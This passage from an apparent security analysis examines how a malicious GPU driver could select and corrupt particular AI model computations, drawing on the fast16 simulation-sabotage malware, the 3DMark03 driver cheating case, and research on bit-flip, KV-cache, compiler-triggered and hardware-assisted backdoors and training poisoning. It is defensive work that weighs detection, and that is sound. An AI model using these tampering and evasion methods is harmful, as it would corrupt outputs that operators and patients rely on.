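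A rule that matches the library GPU kernel catches all ten models, so its precision is 1/10. If one of the other nine models has the same matrix dimensions as the clinic's, adding the dimensions to the rule narrows it to two models and raises its precision to 1/2. A rule that requires the clinic's exact sequence of launches catches only the clinic's model, so its precision is 1.

If the operator updates the serving software and the new version fuses two steps, the exact sequence no longer occurs, so the most precise rule catches nothing. The rule that matches the library GPU kernel probably still catches all ten models, because the update didn't change the matrix multiplication.

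| The rule matches | What it identifies | What breaks it | Models it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a GPU kernel | A function in a library | Renaming; a different library or library version | Potentially most models that use the library |
| Hash of the machine code | One compiled version | Almost any recompilation; another GPU generation | Models that run that exact build |
| Instruction pattern | A type of computation | Heavy rewriting; new kinds of matrix instruction | Nearly all, along with programs that aren't models |
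| Grid and block sizes | Roughly how much work there is | A different load; retuned GPU kernels | An unpredictable mix |
| Matrix dimensions in the arguments | A model's size | Rearranged arguments; splitting the model across GPUs | Models with the same dimensions |
| Buffer sizes | A model's size and number format | Shared memory pools; a different number format | Models with the same dimensions and format |
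| Exact order of launches | One design on one set of software | Fusion; a different library; many updates | Often a single design |

Many deployments can share a single design. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model by training it further, normally changes the values of the weights but not the dimensions of the matrices. If the clinic had fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on its own messages, its launches would look the same as those of every other fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the same software and hardware, so a rule based on launches alone couldn't distinguish them.

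Nor could it pick out a patient. The clinic example required a change to one launch, for one message. In a model with 32 layers and seven weight matrices per layer, a 500-token answer involves about

$$32 \times 7 \times 500 = 112{,}000$$

multiplications by weight matrices. The launches for a message about chest pain look like those for a message about a repeat prescription of the same length. Telling the two messages apart requires the data itself, along with knowledge of how the application encodes text. This is a real obstacle to the most worrying version of the attack. It is less of an obstacle to an attacker who just wants a particular kind of model to become slightly worse.

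### Selection rules in graphics drivers

Graphics drivers have used selection rules for decades, mostly to work around bugs in particular games. Mesa, the open-source collection of graphics drivers, does so openly. Its configuration file could already match programs by exact name, by hash, or by the name and version that the application declares, and a change by Yu, in *driconf*, added matching by a pattern in the executable's name. Mesa's *Environment Variables* also documents settings that let developers replace a game's *shaders*, the small GPU programs that draw a scene, with their own versions.

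These rules can miss a program whose file name varies. The executable of the game *World War Z* includes the name of the store that sold it, so a rule for one store's version missed the others. Nieuwenhuizen (2020) therefore added matching by declared name to *driconf*.

The best-documented case of a driver recognising and replacing particular GPU programs is from 2003. Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003) describes eight ways NVIDIA's drivers detected parts of 3DMark03, Futuremark's graphics card benchmark. When the driver detected the shader that drew water, it apparently discarded it and ran a faster one of its own, which produced similar but not identical water. In the same test, the driver cut off the sky just outside the area that the benchmark's camera normally showed.

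Testers noticed strange rendering when they moved the camera off its usual path. Futuremark then made trivial changes to the benchmark that left the workload the same. In most cases, a change such as swapping two registers in a shader stopped the driver from recognising the benchmark, which suggests that the driver's rules matched the code very closely. On a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra, the score fell 19.4%, from 5,806 to 4,679. (Futuremark calls this a 24.1% drop, but that is how much higher the old score was than the new one.) A card from NVIDIA's competitor ATI lost 1.9%, almost entirely in one test that its driver also seemed to recognise.

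Weinand reported in *NVIDIA Detonator FX 45.23* that the optimisations were active again in a new NVIDIA driver, and that the same type of card scored 5,715 with it, against 4,729 with the older driver. Futuremark (2003) responded in November with another patch and accepted only scores from approved drivers.

The rules broke easily, which is somewhat reassuring for a defender, but NVIDIA's driver quickly recognised the benchmark again. An attacker who can supply one altered driver may also be able to supply the next, with rules that match the new software. Many operators of AI systems also freeze their software versions for months to keep results reproducible, and even a very fragile rule would keep working during that time.

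### Four ways to alter a launch

Once a rule has selected a launch, a malicious driver could change it in several ways. *WarpGuard* defines three classes of attack at the boundary between CPU and GPU: changed GPU kernel code, a substituted GPU kernel, and a changed launch configuration. Its threat model is narrower than that of a driver backdoor, because it assumes that the attacker controls the application and that the driver behaves correctly. The classes are still useful here because they describe what differs in the launch, regardless of who made the change.

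**Changed GPU kernel code.** The attacker modifies the machine code before it reaches the GPU. If the one addition in `vadd` became a subtraction, every entry of `c` would be wrong, but the GPU would follow the same path through the code. *WarpGuard* warns about this variant because a monitor that records only the path would miss it. However, the GPU normally keeps one copy of the code and reuses it for every later launch of that GPU kernel, so the change would affect all of those launches, not just selected ones.

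**Substitution of another GPU kernel.** Applications often include several GPU kernels for similar jobs, for example at different levels of numerical precision. An attacker can swap one for another without modifying either, so both still match their published hashes. *WarpGuard* gives the example of a robot whose obstacle detector is replaced with a legitimate model for a different task, which reports "no obstacle" for most inputs. The example treats a whole model as one GPU kernel, whereas a real network would need many coordinated substitutions. The replacement must also accept the original's arguments, or it will probably crash or produce obviously wrong output. A selection rule that picks the wrong launches could therefore expose the attack.

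**Changed launch configuration.** The code is correct, but the GPU runs it with the wrong number of blocks or threads. If the vector addition ran with 2,048 blocks instead of 4,096, it would compute only

$$2{,}048 \times 256 = 524{,}288$$

of its 1,048,576 sums, and the second half of `c` would contain whatever was in that memory before. Doubling the number of blocks would do nothing, because threads past the end of the lists stop immediately. Other GPU kernels are more sensitive. In *WarpGuard*'s example, which multiplies a matrix by a vector, the block size determines how many steps each thread performs and which memory it reads.

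*WarpGuard*'s definition covers only grid and block sizes, but the arguments matter just as much. Halving the list length passed to `vadd` would also leave half the sums undone, without changing either size. A defender should therefore treat all the launch parameters as one group.

**Changed input or output data.** The driver takes part in copying data to and from the GPU, so a backdoored driver could alter a GPU kernel's inputs before it runs, or its result before the application reads it. *WarpGuard* has no class for this, but driver backdoors require one. The right kernel would still run with the right parameters, and every record of the launch itself would be accurate. In the clinic example, the GPU could correctly compute a score of 2.1 for "urgent", and the driver could then deliver 1.6.

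*WarpGuard* excludes attacks that alter only data inside the GPU and adds that, as far as its authors know, nobody has shown them to be practical. Defenders shouldn't rely on that, because weights are data, and Eclypsium's researchers changed a model's answers by altering its weights in memory. They didn't do it through a driver, but a driver would have had easier access.

### Tools that already intercept launches

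Development tools commonly include the individual abilities such a backdoor would use. CUPTI, the library that many CUDA profilers use, lets a tool run its own code whenever a program enters or leaves a function of the CUDA runtime or driver. According to NVIDIA, it can also trace GPU kernel executions and memory copies. CUPTI is meant to measure programs, not to change what they compute.

NVBit, a research prototype from NVIDIA, goes further. According to NVIDIA, an NVBit tool can inspect a GPU kernel's machine code when it first loads and insert function calls before or after any instruction. It can also remove instructions, though NVIDIA doesn't guarantee that the program will still work. None of this requires the program's source code. *NVBit*, the 2019 paper that introduced the tool, emphasises that users can apply it selectively to precompiled libraries. This matters for AI because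 much of a model's computation runs in libraries whose source code NVIDIA doesn't publish.

Electrical faults and cosmic rays occasionally corrupt a calculation, so engineers introduce errors on purpose to learn how a system such as a self-driving car will respond. *NVBitFI* describes a tool, built on NVBit, that injects errors into GPU programs while they run. It modifies only the launches the engineer wants to disturb, which keeps the slowdown small.

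Of these examples, *NVBitFI* comes closest to a driver backdoor because it corrupts the results of selected launches in a program without access to the source code. It removes most of the doubt about whether selective alteration is technically possible on NVIDIA's GPUs. But the engineer using it chooses the launches, starts the tool openly and wants to see the errors. It therefore doesn't show that a rule could reliably find the right launches in someone else's software, or that the altered results would look normal.

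Because these tools are legitimate, finding interception software on a machine does not necessarily mean it has been attacked. The software is normal on a developer's workstation, but its presence on a server that only runs a finished model needs an explanation.

### What a defender has to cover

A check that catches one class of alteration can easily miss the others. The table below assumes that the checking software is uncompromised and that the defender has correct reference values.

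| What changes | Example with `vadd` | Does a hash of the code on the GPU reveal it? | Does a record of launches reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel code | Subtracts instead of adding | Yes | Only if it includes a hash of the code |
| Choice of GPU kernel | A different, unmodified GPU kernel runs | Not if the check accepts any known GPU kernel | Yes, if the defender has a list of which GPU kernel belongs at each point in the program |
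| Launch parameters | Half the blocks, or half the list length | No | Yes, if it includes the arguments as well as the sizes |
| Input or output data | `c` changes after the addition | No | No; the defender has to check the numbers |

Reference values are hard to obtain for GPU kernels that AI frameworks generate while a program runs. *WarpGuard* leaves these for future work because no precompiled file contains them. The defender would have to generate the same kernels on a trusted machine, with the same compiler version and for the same type of GPU.

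The checking software also needs a source of information that a malicious driver can't falsify. CUPTI and NVBit depend on the driver, so their reports are only as reliable as the driver. The same is true of *WarpGuard*, which wasn't designed to detect a malicious driver.

Tests of a model's outputs are useful only if they trigger the selection rule. A general GPU test could miss a rule that depends on one model's exact sequence of launches, so at least some tests should use the production model with its real software, input lengths and load. A defender could also adapt Futuremark's method by running the same model and inputs with a change that shouldn't matter, such as using a different matrix-multiplication library or turning fusion off. The answers should agree apart from small rounding differences. A larger difference would need to be explained, though an ordinary software bug is a more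 likely cause than a backdoor.

This comparison works best against narrow rules, because small changes to the program tend to stop them from matching. A broad rule might match both versions and alter them in the same way. To catch that, the defender needs correct answers from a machine that doesn't use the suspect driver. One clean result doesn't prove much. Ordinary profilers can already select every seventh launch, so a malicious rule could also leave most launches unaltered, including all of those in a short test.

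## Fast16, a driver that falsified selected calculations

No known GPU driver alters selected computations, but fast16, a Windows driver from 2005, could do something very similar on CPUs. It recognised certain engineering programs, let a simulation run until it reached a particular stage, and then lowered some of the results. Its code is the best available evidence of how a selection rule can work without human guidance, but what it did to its victims is mostly guesswork.

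SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, published the first public analysis, *fast16*, in April 2026. Symantec's *Fast16* followed in May. Both describe malware with two main parts. A carrier program installed the malware and copied it to other machines, and a kernel-mode driver inside the carrier, fast16.sys, falsified calculations.

### How it chose a program

Fast16.sys was a file-system driver that loaded while Windows was starting and sat between the disk and the programs that read from it. Windows reads a program's code from disk before running it, so the driver could inspect and change that code on its way into memory.

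The driver first checked whether the file's name ended in .EXE and whether text beginning with "Intel" followed the file's headers. Intel's compilers often left such text, so this quick test ruled out most other software. The driver then compared the code with 101 patching rules, each of which paired a byte pattern with an action. Wildcards in the patterns let one rule match several compiled versions of the same code, and some rules applied only after others had matched. This method tolerates more variation than a hash of the machine code, but it is much stricter than a pattern that matches any matrix multiplication.

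SentinelLABS turned the rules into search signatures and ran them on a large collection of software from the period to see which programs they would match. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. The strongest matches were in LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese suite for designing buildings; and MOHID, which models water.

A July 2026 follow-up by SentinelLABS, reproduced in Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, found that even this short list was too long. The matches in LS-DYNA formed a meaningful sequence of changes, but those in PKPM and MOHID were haphazard fragments, often triggered by generic compiler-generated code. PKPM is also a less likely target because every PKPM file with a known build date in the April analysis is newer than the driver. The rules were therefore narrow but not perfectly precise, and fast16 might have damaged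 software that its makers had no interest in.

Symantec sorted the rules into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of a simulation program. A group for an older version seems to come after a group for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the victims saw strange results and went back to the older version, and that fast16's makers then added rules for it. If so, the makers knew which version their victims were running. This reading assumes that the makers added the groups in the order they appear, which nobody can check with only one known sample.

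### How it chose the moment

Engineers also use LS-DYNA to simulate car crashes, so the altered code falsified results only when the simulation's settings and values also met certain conditions. In LS-DYNA, according to Symantec, it checked whether the user had selected one of three models for high explosives. It then did nothing until certain values had grown to five times their starting level, which restricted it to full-scale runs. Finally, the simulated material had to reach a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only when an implosion device compresses it.

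Past that threshold, the code multiplied the calculated stresses by a factor that fell steadily, reaching 1% at a density of 60. With a straight line between the two points, the factor at density $\rho$ is

$$s(\rho) = 1 - 0.99 \times \frac{\rho - 30}{30} \qquad (30 \le \rho \le 60).$$

The stresses come out about 5% too low at a density of 31.5 and about 10% too low at 33, the density in Symantec's test. There is no sudden jump at the threshold that would reveal the alteration.

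The security blog Reversemode had found the same pattern a few weeks earlier. *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) describes a function that leaves low values alone, scales middle values along a line and replaces high values with a fixed one. The function calculated the line once, from values the simulation had already produced, and then reused it. Reversemode couldn't tell what physical quantity the numbers measured and guessed that they concerned the strength of a material. That guess was probably wrong, because two of the numbers, 60 and 48, appear in Symantec's analysis as densities, but the two accounts still fit together well.

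Only some of fast16's systematic errors were subtle. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, said in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that engineers would probably not have found a reduction of 1 to 5% unusual. By the formula above, though, the error stays that small only up to a density of about 31.5. Another of fast16's alterations cut its output to 10% of the true value in a single step. Symantec also notes that changing one output and not the others makes a simulation inconsistent with itself, which an expert might notice.

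### A clean file and a second wrong answer

The driver patched the code in memory and left the program file on disk unchanged. An engineer who moved the disk to a clean machine and hashed the file would have found nothing wrong. On the infected machine, a hashing tool would have read the file through fast16's driver, and neither SentinelLABS nor Symantec reports whether it would have received the original or the patched code.

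The carrier searched the local network for other Windows machines, copied itself to those it could log in to, and could install the driver there as well. SentinelLABS found that it relied on weak or default administrator passwords to log in. People who doubt a result often rerun the calculation on a nearby computer. If both machines had the driver, the second calculation would have had the same error as the first, and the engineer would have taken the agreement as confirmation.

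This only worked among machines that fast16 could infect. SentinelLABS notes that a calculation on a separate system would have exposed it. Symantec found that the carrier checked network addresses to stay within the local network. By default, it also did not install itself on machines where it found any of 18 security products. A colleague whose computer had one of these products would probably have got the right answer, which would not have matched the result from an infected machine.

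### How it stayed unrecognised until 2026

The name "fast16" became public in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools apparently from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed drivers that the agency's operators might find on a target's computer, with advice on what to do about each. The advice for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on".

In October 2017, someone uploaded the carrier to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus engines. Nearly nine years later, only one engine flagged it, and with limited confidence. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found the sample in 2019. According to Zero Day, he tried for years to decipher it before he and Vitaly Kamluk, an independent researcher, turned to AI for help.

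The driver fast16.sys was hard to identify partly because it resembled an ordinary rootkit, malware that hides an intruder's presence. Most human analysts who looked at it mistook it for one, as did the AI models that SentinelLABS first set to work on it alone. The models were more useful as assistants, cutting a three-week job for an expert to 8 to 10 hours for someone less experienced. By July 2026, one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had completed the whole investigation in each of its three runs, with people supervising.

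In one of those runs, Sol saw that some rules also matched PKPM and MOHID, and wrongly proposed that fast16 might be a harmless compatibility component. It dropped the idea after checking whether the matches produced a working set of changes. An analyst examining a suspicious GPU driver could make the same mistake, since legitimate drivers contain many rules that detect particular programs and adjust them for good reasons.

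### Where the analyses differ and what remains inferred

The two companies agree on how the driver selected programs and patched their code. They differ on what it was for.

| | SentinelLABS, April 2026 | Symantec, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs targeted | Three candidates: LS-DYNA, PKPM and MOHID | LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, a similar simulation program |
| Calculations targeted | Precise physical simulations of an unknown kind | Simulations of nuclear detonations |
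| Likely effect | Slower research, worse engineering, perhaps catastrophic damage | Delay and disruption, which the victims may have noticed |
| Age | At least five years older than Stuxnet | About two years older than Stuxnet |

Stuxnet is the malware that the United States and Israel used to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges. The two ages probably differ because Stuxnet was active from 2007 but was discovered only in 2010. Zero Day argues that the Fast16 and Stuxnet operations overlapped, because Stuxnet was already in development in 2005.

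Symantec had better evidence about which programs were targeted, because it traced what the patches did once they were in place. SentinelLABS's follow-up supports LS-DYNA as a target and drops PKPM and MOHID. AUTODYN is less certain, because SentinelLABS asked its AI models to test Symantec's claim about it, but the follow-up doesn't report the result.

The effect on the victims is also unclear. In Zero Day's account, the engineers saw pressures too low and concluded their design had failed. But in Symantec's test, the altered simulation showed the material compressing more than it should, and Symantec leaves open whether users would have seen a false failure, a false success or just odd numbers. Albright doubts that wrong figures ever made it into real hardware.

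The target country can't be identified from the code. Albright infers that it was Iran from the timing, the focus on uranium and the access that the makers needed, but he can't exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. The leaked list suggests that the NSA knew of fast16 and didn't regard it as a threat. Zero Day takes this as a sign that the United States, Israel or another ally wrote it, which is a reasonable inference, though the list is weak evidence. The Hacker News (2026) more cautiously attributes the leaked tools to a group with suspected ties to the NSA. Fountain (2026), reporting for NPR in June, got no comment from the CIA or the NSA and no reply from the Israeli military.

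Even the evidence that someone used fast16 is indirect. Its place on the list suggests that operators might find it on real machines, and an experiment would be unlikely to need rules for so many program versions.

### What carries over to GPUs

Fast16 automatically selected which calculations to corrupt, using rules that its makers had written in advance for software they didn't control. With the error-injection tool NVBitFI, by contrast, an engineer chooses which GPU kernel launches to corrupt. Fast16's combination of a privileged driver, a narrow selection rule and a systematic error that can pass for a real result would be just as useful to someone attacking a model on a GPU.

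Launch parameters can't distinguish the clinic's urgent messages from its routine ones, but fast16 also suggests how an attacker might try to do so. LS-DYNA simulates both car crashes and detonations, and fast16 distinguished them by checking the calculation's settings and values. This was fairly easy on a CPU because the patched code ran within the program and could read the values directly. When a GPU driver handles a launch, it mostly has the addresses of values stored in GPU memory.

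An attacker would also need to know what the values mean. Fast16's makers could choose a density threshold from a physics textbook because density means the same thing in every simulation. The numbers inside a neural network have no such agreed meaning, so an attacker would have to study the clinic's particular model to find one that reliably indicates chest pain, and fine-tuning could change which number that is.

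The fast16 driver won't run on Windows 7 or later, so the sample itself is no danger to a modern AI server. It also had to intercept files because it had no other part in the simulation. A GPU driver doesn't need to do this because it already delivers code and arguments to the GPU.

The programs fast16 targeted also changed unusually rarely. The machine code in a build of LS-DYNA stayed the same until the customer installed another version. AI software changes more often, so narrow rules would go out of date sooner. That means a similar attack would take more work, but it doesn't rule one out. Fast16's makers had the same problem on a smaller scale, and they seem to have dealt with it by finding out what their victims had installed and writing new rules.

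## What altered computations could do to a model

Because the numbers inside a neural network have no agreed meaning, it would be much easier to make a model worse than to make it do something in particular. The possible effects, from easiest to hardest to achieve, are:

- a crash, or output that is obviously garbage
- a general loss of accuracy
- wrong answers on inputs the attacker has chosen
- a behaviour the attacker has chosen, which appears only with a chosen trigger

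### When a changed number changes the answer

Many altered numbers would not change the answer. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and in the simplest setting outputs the token with the highest score. The scores come from a final matrix multiplication, $y = Wx$, in which $W$ has one row per token.

Suppose the clinic also uses a model to draft replies, and the draft so far reads "Please come in". In a real model $x$ would contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough here. With $x = (2, 1, 3)$, the two leading tokens score

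$$y_{\text{today}} = 1.0 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 4.0$$

$$y_{\text{tomorrow}} = 0.7 \times 2 + 1.0 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 3.9$$

and the model writes "today". Here is what happens if something alters the result of the multiplication:

| Alteration | "today" | "tomorrow" | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 3.90 | today |
| Lower "today" by 0.05 | 3.95 | 3.90 | today |
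| Lower "today" by 0.15 | 3.85 | 3.90 | tomorrow |
| Raise every score by 5 | 9.00 | 8.90 | today |

Raising every score by 5 is by far the largest change, and it does nothing, because only the differences between scores matter. If an alteration adds $e_1$ to the score for "today" and $e_2$ to the score for "tomorrow", the choice flips when

$$e_2 - e_1 > 4.0 - 3.9 = 0.1.$$

If the original scores had been 9.0 and 3.9, lowering "today" by 0.15 would have made no difference.

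Many applications pick each token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. Even the change of 0.05 then has a small effect, lowering the probability of "today" from 52.5% to 51.2% if these are the only two plausible tokens. A different token can also change everything after it, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

The effect of altering an earlier layer is harder to predict, because the remaining layers may shrink the change to nothing or amplify it. An attacker who wants the model to output "tomorrow" would therefore find it easiest to alter the final multiplication, but would still have to know which row of $W$ belongs to that word.

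### Crashes and lost accuracy

An attacker needs almost no knowledge of a model to crash it or ruin its output. If a GPU kernel gets a wrong memory address, the program will often stop with an error. Floating-point formats also include a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as zero divided by zero. Any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN, so a single misplaced NaN can ruin the entire output. An operator would notice either failure quickly but would probably blame a bug.

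Lowering accuracy without a crash takes a little more care. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, flipped single bits in the weights of five image-recognition models on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. They used Rowhammer, the electrical disturbance between memory cells that *GPUBreach* later exploited as well. The effect depended almost entirely on which bit flipped. The models stored each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, which has a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a mantissa that holds the digits. Turning the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by

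$$2^{16} = 65{,}536,$$

so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311. The mantissa bits that Lin and colleagues flipped change a weight by about 6% at most.

*GPUBreach* used the same five models but changed the code instead of the weights. Its attack disabled one branch instruction, which decides where a program goes next, in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library. The accuracy figures line up closely:

| Model | Normal accuracy | Exponent bit flipped, Lin and colleagues | Mantissa bit flipped, Lin and colleagues | One branch disabled, *GPUBreach* |
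|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 0.10% | 56.6% | 0.12% |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 0.08% | 72.2% | 0.10% |
| ResNet50 | 80.3% | 0.08% | 80.2% | 0.10% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.08% | 77.2% | 0.10% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.9% | 0.04% | 69.8% | 0.10% |

The models sort pictures into 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score 0.1%. The weight attack results are the worst from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight. But eight attempts with the exponent bit were usually enough to destroy nearly all the accuracy.

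The code attack needed a more careful search. The researchers first disabled branches at random, but after 1,000 tries over 24 hours they had found none that ruined accuracy across the models. A systematic search of 5,436 branches then found one in under two hours. Running times changed by less than 7%, and four of the five models got slightly faster. So a random change to GPU code is unlikely to be a useful attack, but someone with a copy of the same library can find a harmful one fairly quickly.

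The attacker in *GPUHammer* was an ordinary user who ran CUDA programs on a GPU shared with the victim and had no control over the driver. The attack required error-correcting memory to be off, because that memory repairs single flipped bits. Error correction wouldn't help against a backdoored driver, because the driver would write its altered value in the normal way and the memory would store it with a matching check code.

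Neither experiment was designed to cause a small drop in performance, such as from 80% to 77%. A drop that small would be far harder to notice and possibly harder to produce, since most of the changes tested either did almost nothing or destroyed the model.

### Wrong answers on chosen inputs

An attacker can make a model fail on one input and not on others by exploiting a near-tie between two answers. Computers round the result of each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and different GPUs add in different orders. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 100 × 100 matrix filled with 0.01. The squares of its entries should add up to exactly 1, but an NVIDIA A100 gives about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905.

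Such differences normally don't matter, but Möller and colleagues edited image-recognition models to make them matter. They chose a picture, adjusted the weights until the model's top two answers for it were almost tied, and then tried small further edits until two GPUs gave different answers. Across three models and five GPU setups, the average success rate was at least 94%, except for one pair of setups that computed bit-identical results for one of the models. The edited models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance.

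The method worked more than half the time with up to four chosen pictures, but was ineffective with larger sets. After one step of further training on clean data, at most 6% of the backdoors still worked.

Möller and colleagues' attacker edits the model and leaves the GPUs and their drivers unchanged, whereas a driver backdoor would alter the computations of an unmodified model. The experiment is still relevant to drivers because it shows how small a numerical change is needed when an answer is close to a tie. But a malicious driver would mostly run models that had not been prepared this way, and it would have to make larger changes to flip a confident answer.

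*CacheTrap* (2025) uses Rowhammer to flip one bit in the KV cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for each token in GPU memory as it reads a prompt. The attack leaves the model's weights and code unchanged. It steered the model to whichever of four possible answers the attacker wanted, and it succeeded every time in the configurations the researchers report. A kernel-mode driver could change the bit without Rowhammer, but its author would still need to know which bit to change, and that depends on the model and on how the serving software arranges its memory.

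The attacker in both experiments also knew when to act, whereas a driver would have to recognise the input as it arrived. It could in principle recognise an exact copy of a known message, because the same software always turns the same text into the same token numbers. But patients describe chest pain in different words, and recognising the topic takes something closer to a language model than a selection rule.

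### A chosen behaviour on a chosen trigger

This is what people usually mean by a backdoor in a neural network. *ROBBIN* (2026) writes it as two conditions on a model $f$ with weights $w$. It must give the correct label $y$ for a normal input $x$, and the attacker's label $t^*$ once a trigger $\delta$ has been added:

$$f(x, w) = y, \qquad f(x + \delta, w) = t^*.$$

Most attacks put the backdoor in $w$. A driver backdoor would leave $w$ as it was and change how the machine computes $f$.

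Changing an image classifier's answer could be fairly simple. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, HAMLOCK, in which an edited model produces an unusually large internal value when it receives the trigger. A small malicious circuit detects this value and adds a large constant to the score of the attacker's class. One addition at the right place is enough because the classifier gives only one answer.

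A language model chooses hundreds of tokens in a row, and the right choice at each step depends on the text so far. If a backdoored driver added 5 to the score for "tomorrow" at every step, a clinic's drafting model would soon write "tomorrow tomorrow tomorrow". Producing a fluent, misleading reply requires changing the scores differently at each token, and whoever chooses those changes needs to understand the text.

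A driver receives only arrays of numbers, without labels for what they represent. Someone with a copy of the model could work out in advance what some of the numbers represent by running the model on many examples, but the results might not apply to another version.

Amgain and colleagues first tried adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal values, which can steer it towards a general behaviour such as refusing requests. The patterns can span thousands of numbers, and the attack became much weaker when they kept only a few. They therefore split the backdoor between the model's weights and the hardware. The edited weights contain the unwanted behaviour but keep it dormant. The hardware detects the trigger with at most eight comparisons between internal values, then overwrites a few other values once. This activates the behaviour, and the model writes the rest of the reply without further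 changes.

The attack made Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, refuse 99.9% of prompts that contained the trigger, compared with 3.3% without the malicious hardware. When the aim was to make models comply with harmful requests, the success rate was about 82%. In another version, the trigger was a word that the model wrote, so a filter on users' prompts would not have caught it. That version worked 99.7% of the time on Qwen2.5-3B, but it also raised refusals on ordinary prompts from about 10% to 17%, which an attentive operator might notice.

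The main limitation for a driver is the need to edit the weights. The clinic's hash check would catch changes to the weight files. A malicious driver could instead edit the weights on their way to the GPU, but its author would have to prepare those edits for one particular model. Amgain and colleagues assume an attacker who has the full model and also supplies the accelerator, which is much more than a driver's author would normally have. The chip design in which they built their circuit also appears to be for a far smaller model than the ones they report on, so their success rates probably come from a software imitation of the circuit.

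### A dormant trigger that an honest compiler activates

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, got a chosen behaviour on a chosen trigger with no malicious software on the victim's machine at all. Before deploying a model, developers often compile it, which merges and reorders its operations to make it faster. In one of the paper's examples, a compiler simplifies

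$$\frac{(0.1x + 0.3) - 0.1}{\sqrt{1.0}} \quad \text{to} \quad 0.1x + 0.2.$$

The two are mathematically equal but round differently. In tests on ordinary models, the differences were below one millionth and never changed an answer.

Chen and colleagues built models that amplify these differences. They designed a trigger, a small patch in the corner of a picture, that produces large values early in the network. They set a threshold that those values cross only in the compiled version, then trained the rest of the network to give the attacker's answer whenever the values crossed it.

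The experiments covered six image models and three standard compilers, on a CPU and on a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's answer no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation, the trigger worked 96.6% to 100% of the time, while the compiled and uncompiled versions agreed on at least 99.9% of normal pictures. The experiments don't test a malicious driver, because the attacker controls the model and the compiler works correctly. However, a driver that compiles PTX could presumably introduce the same kind of rounding differences by accident.

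The researchers also examined 100 popular models that nobody had tampered with. For 31 of them, they found image fragments that made the compiled model disagree with the original at least 80% of the time. These fragments are large, and the researchers found them by searching for near-ties, so users will rarely encounter one. But the result matters to a defender who compares answers from two machines, because ordinary rounding can cause a disagreement on a near-tie. Such a disagreement is much weaker evidence of tampering than one where the model was confident.

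| Experiment | Effect | What the attacker controlled | Difference from a malicious driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Accuracy falls to chance | A program on the same GPU, which flipped bits in the weights | The damage affects every input and remains until the weights are reloaded |
| *GPUBreach* | Accuracy falls to chance | GPU memory, including the library's code | The change affects every use of that code, with no selection rule |
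| *CacheTrap* | A chosen answer out of four | One bit of the model's temporary memory | The attacker times each attack and uses a hardware weakness |
| Möller and colleagues | A wrong answer on a chosen picture, on some GPUs | The model's weights | The driver and GPU are honest |
| Chen and colleagues | A chosen answer on a chosen trigger | The model's weights | The compiler and driver are honest |
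| Amgain and colleagues | A chosen behaviour on a chosen trigger | The weights and the accelerator | The attacker prepares the model and the hardware together |

A malicious driver could probably easily lower a model's overall accuracy. There is much less evidence that it could make a language model follow an attacker's instructions if the attacker had not altered the model beforehand. Every experiment in the table that used a trigger to produce a chosen behaviour relied on weights the attacker had edited.

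### Inference and training

Using a finished model is called *inference*, and it doesn't change the weights. If a driver has altered only the results of launches, then installing a clean driver and restarting the application ends the problem, and the next answer will be correct. (What people did with the earlier answers is another matter. A patient may already have stayed at home.)

Training is different because each step builds on the one before. In the simplest form, training changes a weight $w$ by

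$$w \leftarrow w - \eta g,$$

where $g$, the gradient, says how the model's error depends on that weight, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.0001 and a driver adds 0.01 to $g$. One altered step moves the weight by a millionth. Ten thousand altered steps in the same direction move it by 0.01, if nothing pushes it back. For a weight of 0.02, that is a large change.

Training tends to correct random errors that make the model worse, because each new gradient depends on the current weights. It is less likely to correct a hidden behaviour that doesn't hurt performance on the training data.

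In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested what a malicious layer beneath the model can do during training. They wrote an add-on for ONNX Runtime, a library for training and running models. An accomplice put one picture with a trigger, a false label and a faint hidden mark into the training data. The add-on recognised the mark, fed the picture back to the model in 200 later batches and multiplied its influence by five, so the picture counted roughly a thousand times.

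One bad picture did almost nothing without the add-on. In a standard test with ten categories, a white patch triggered the backdoor 0.3% of the time without the add-on and 97.2% of the time with it. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the figures were 0.1% and 92.9%. With a subtler trigger, the backdoor still worked about 98% of the time after a standard defence that removes little-used parts of the network and retrains the rest.

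The add-on had far better information than a driver would have. ONNX Runtime gave it the gradients by name, along with the labels and a count of the training steps, while a driver would have to work out which buffer was which. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how long the damage lasts than of what a driver could do.

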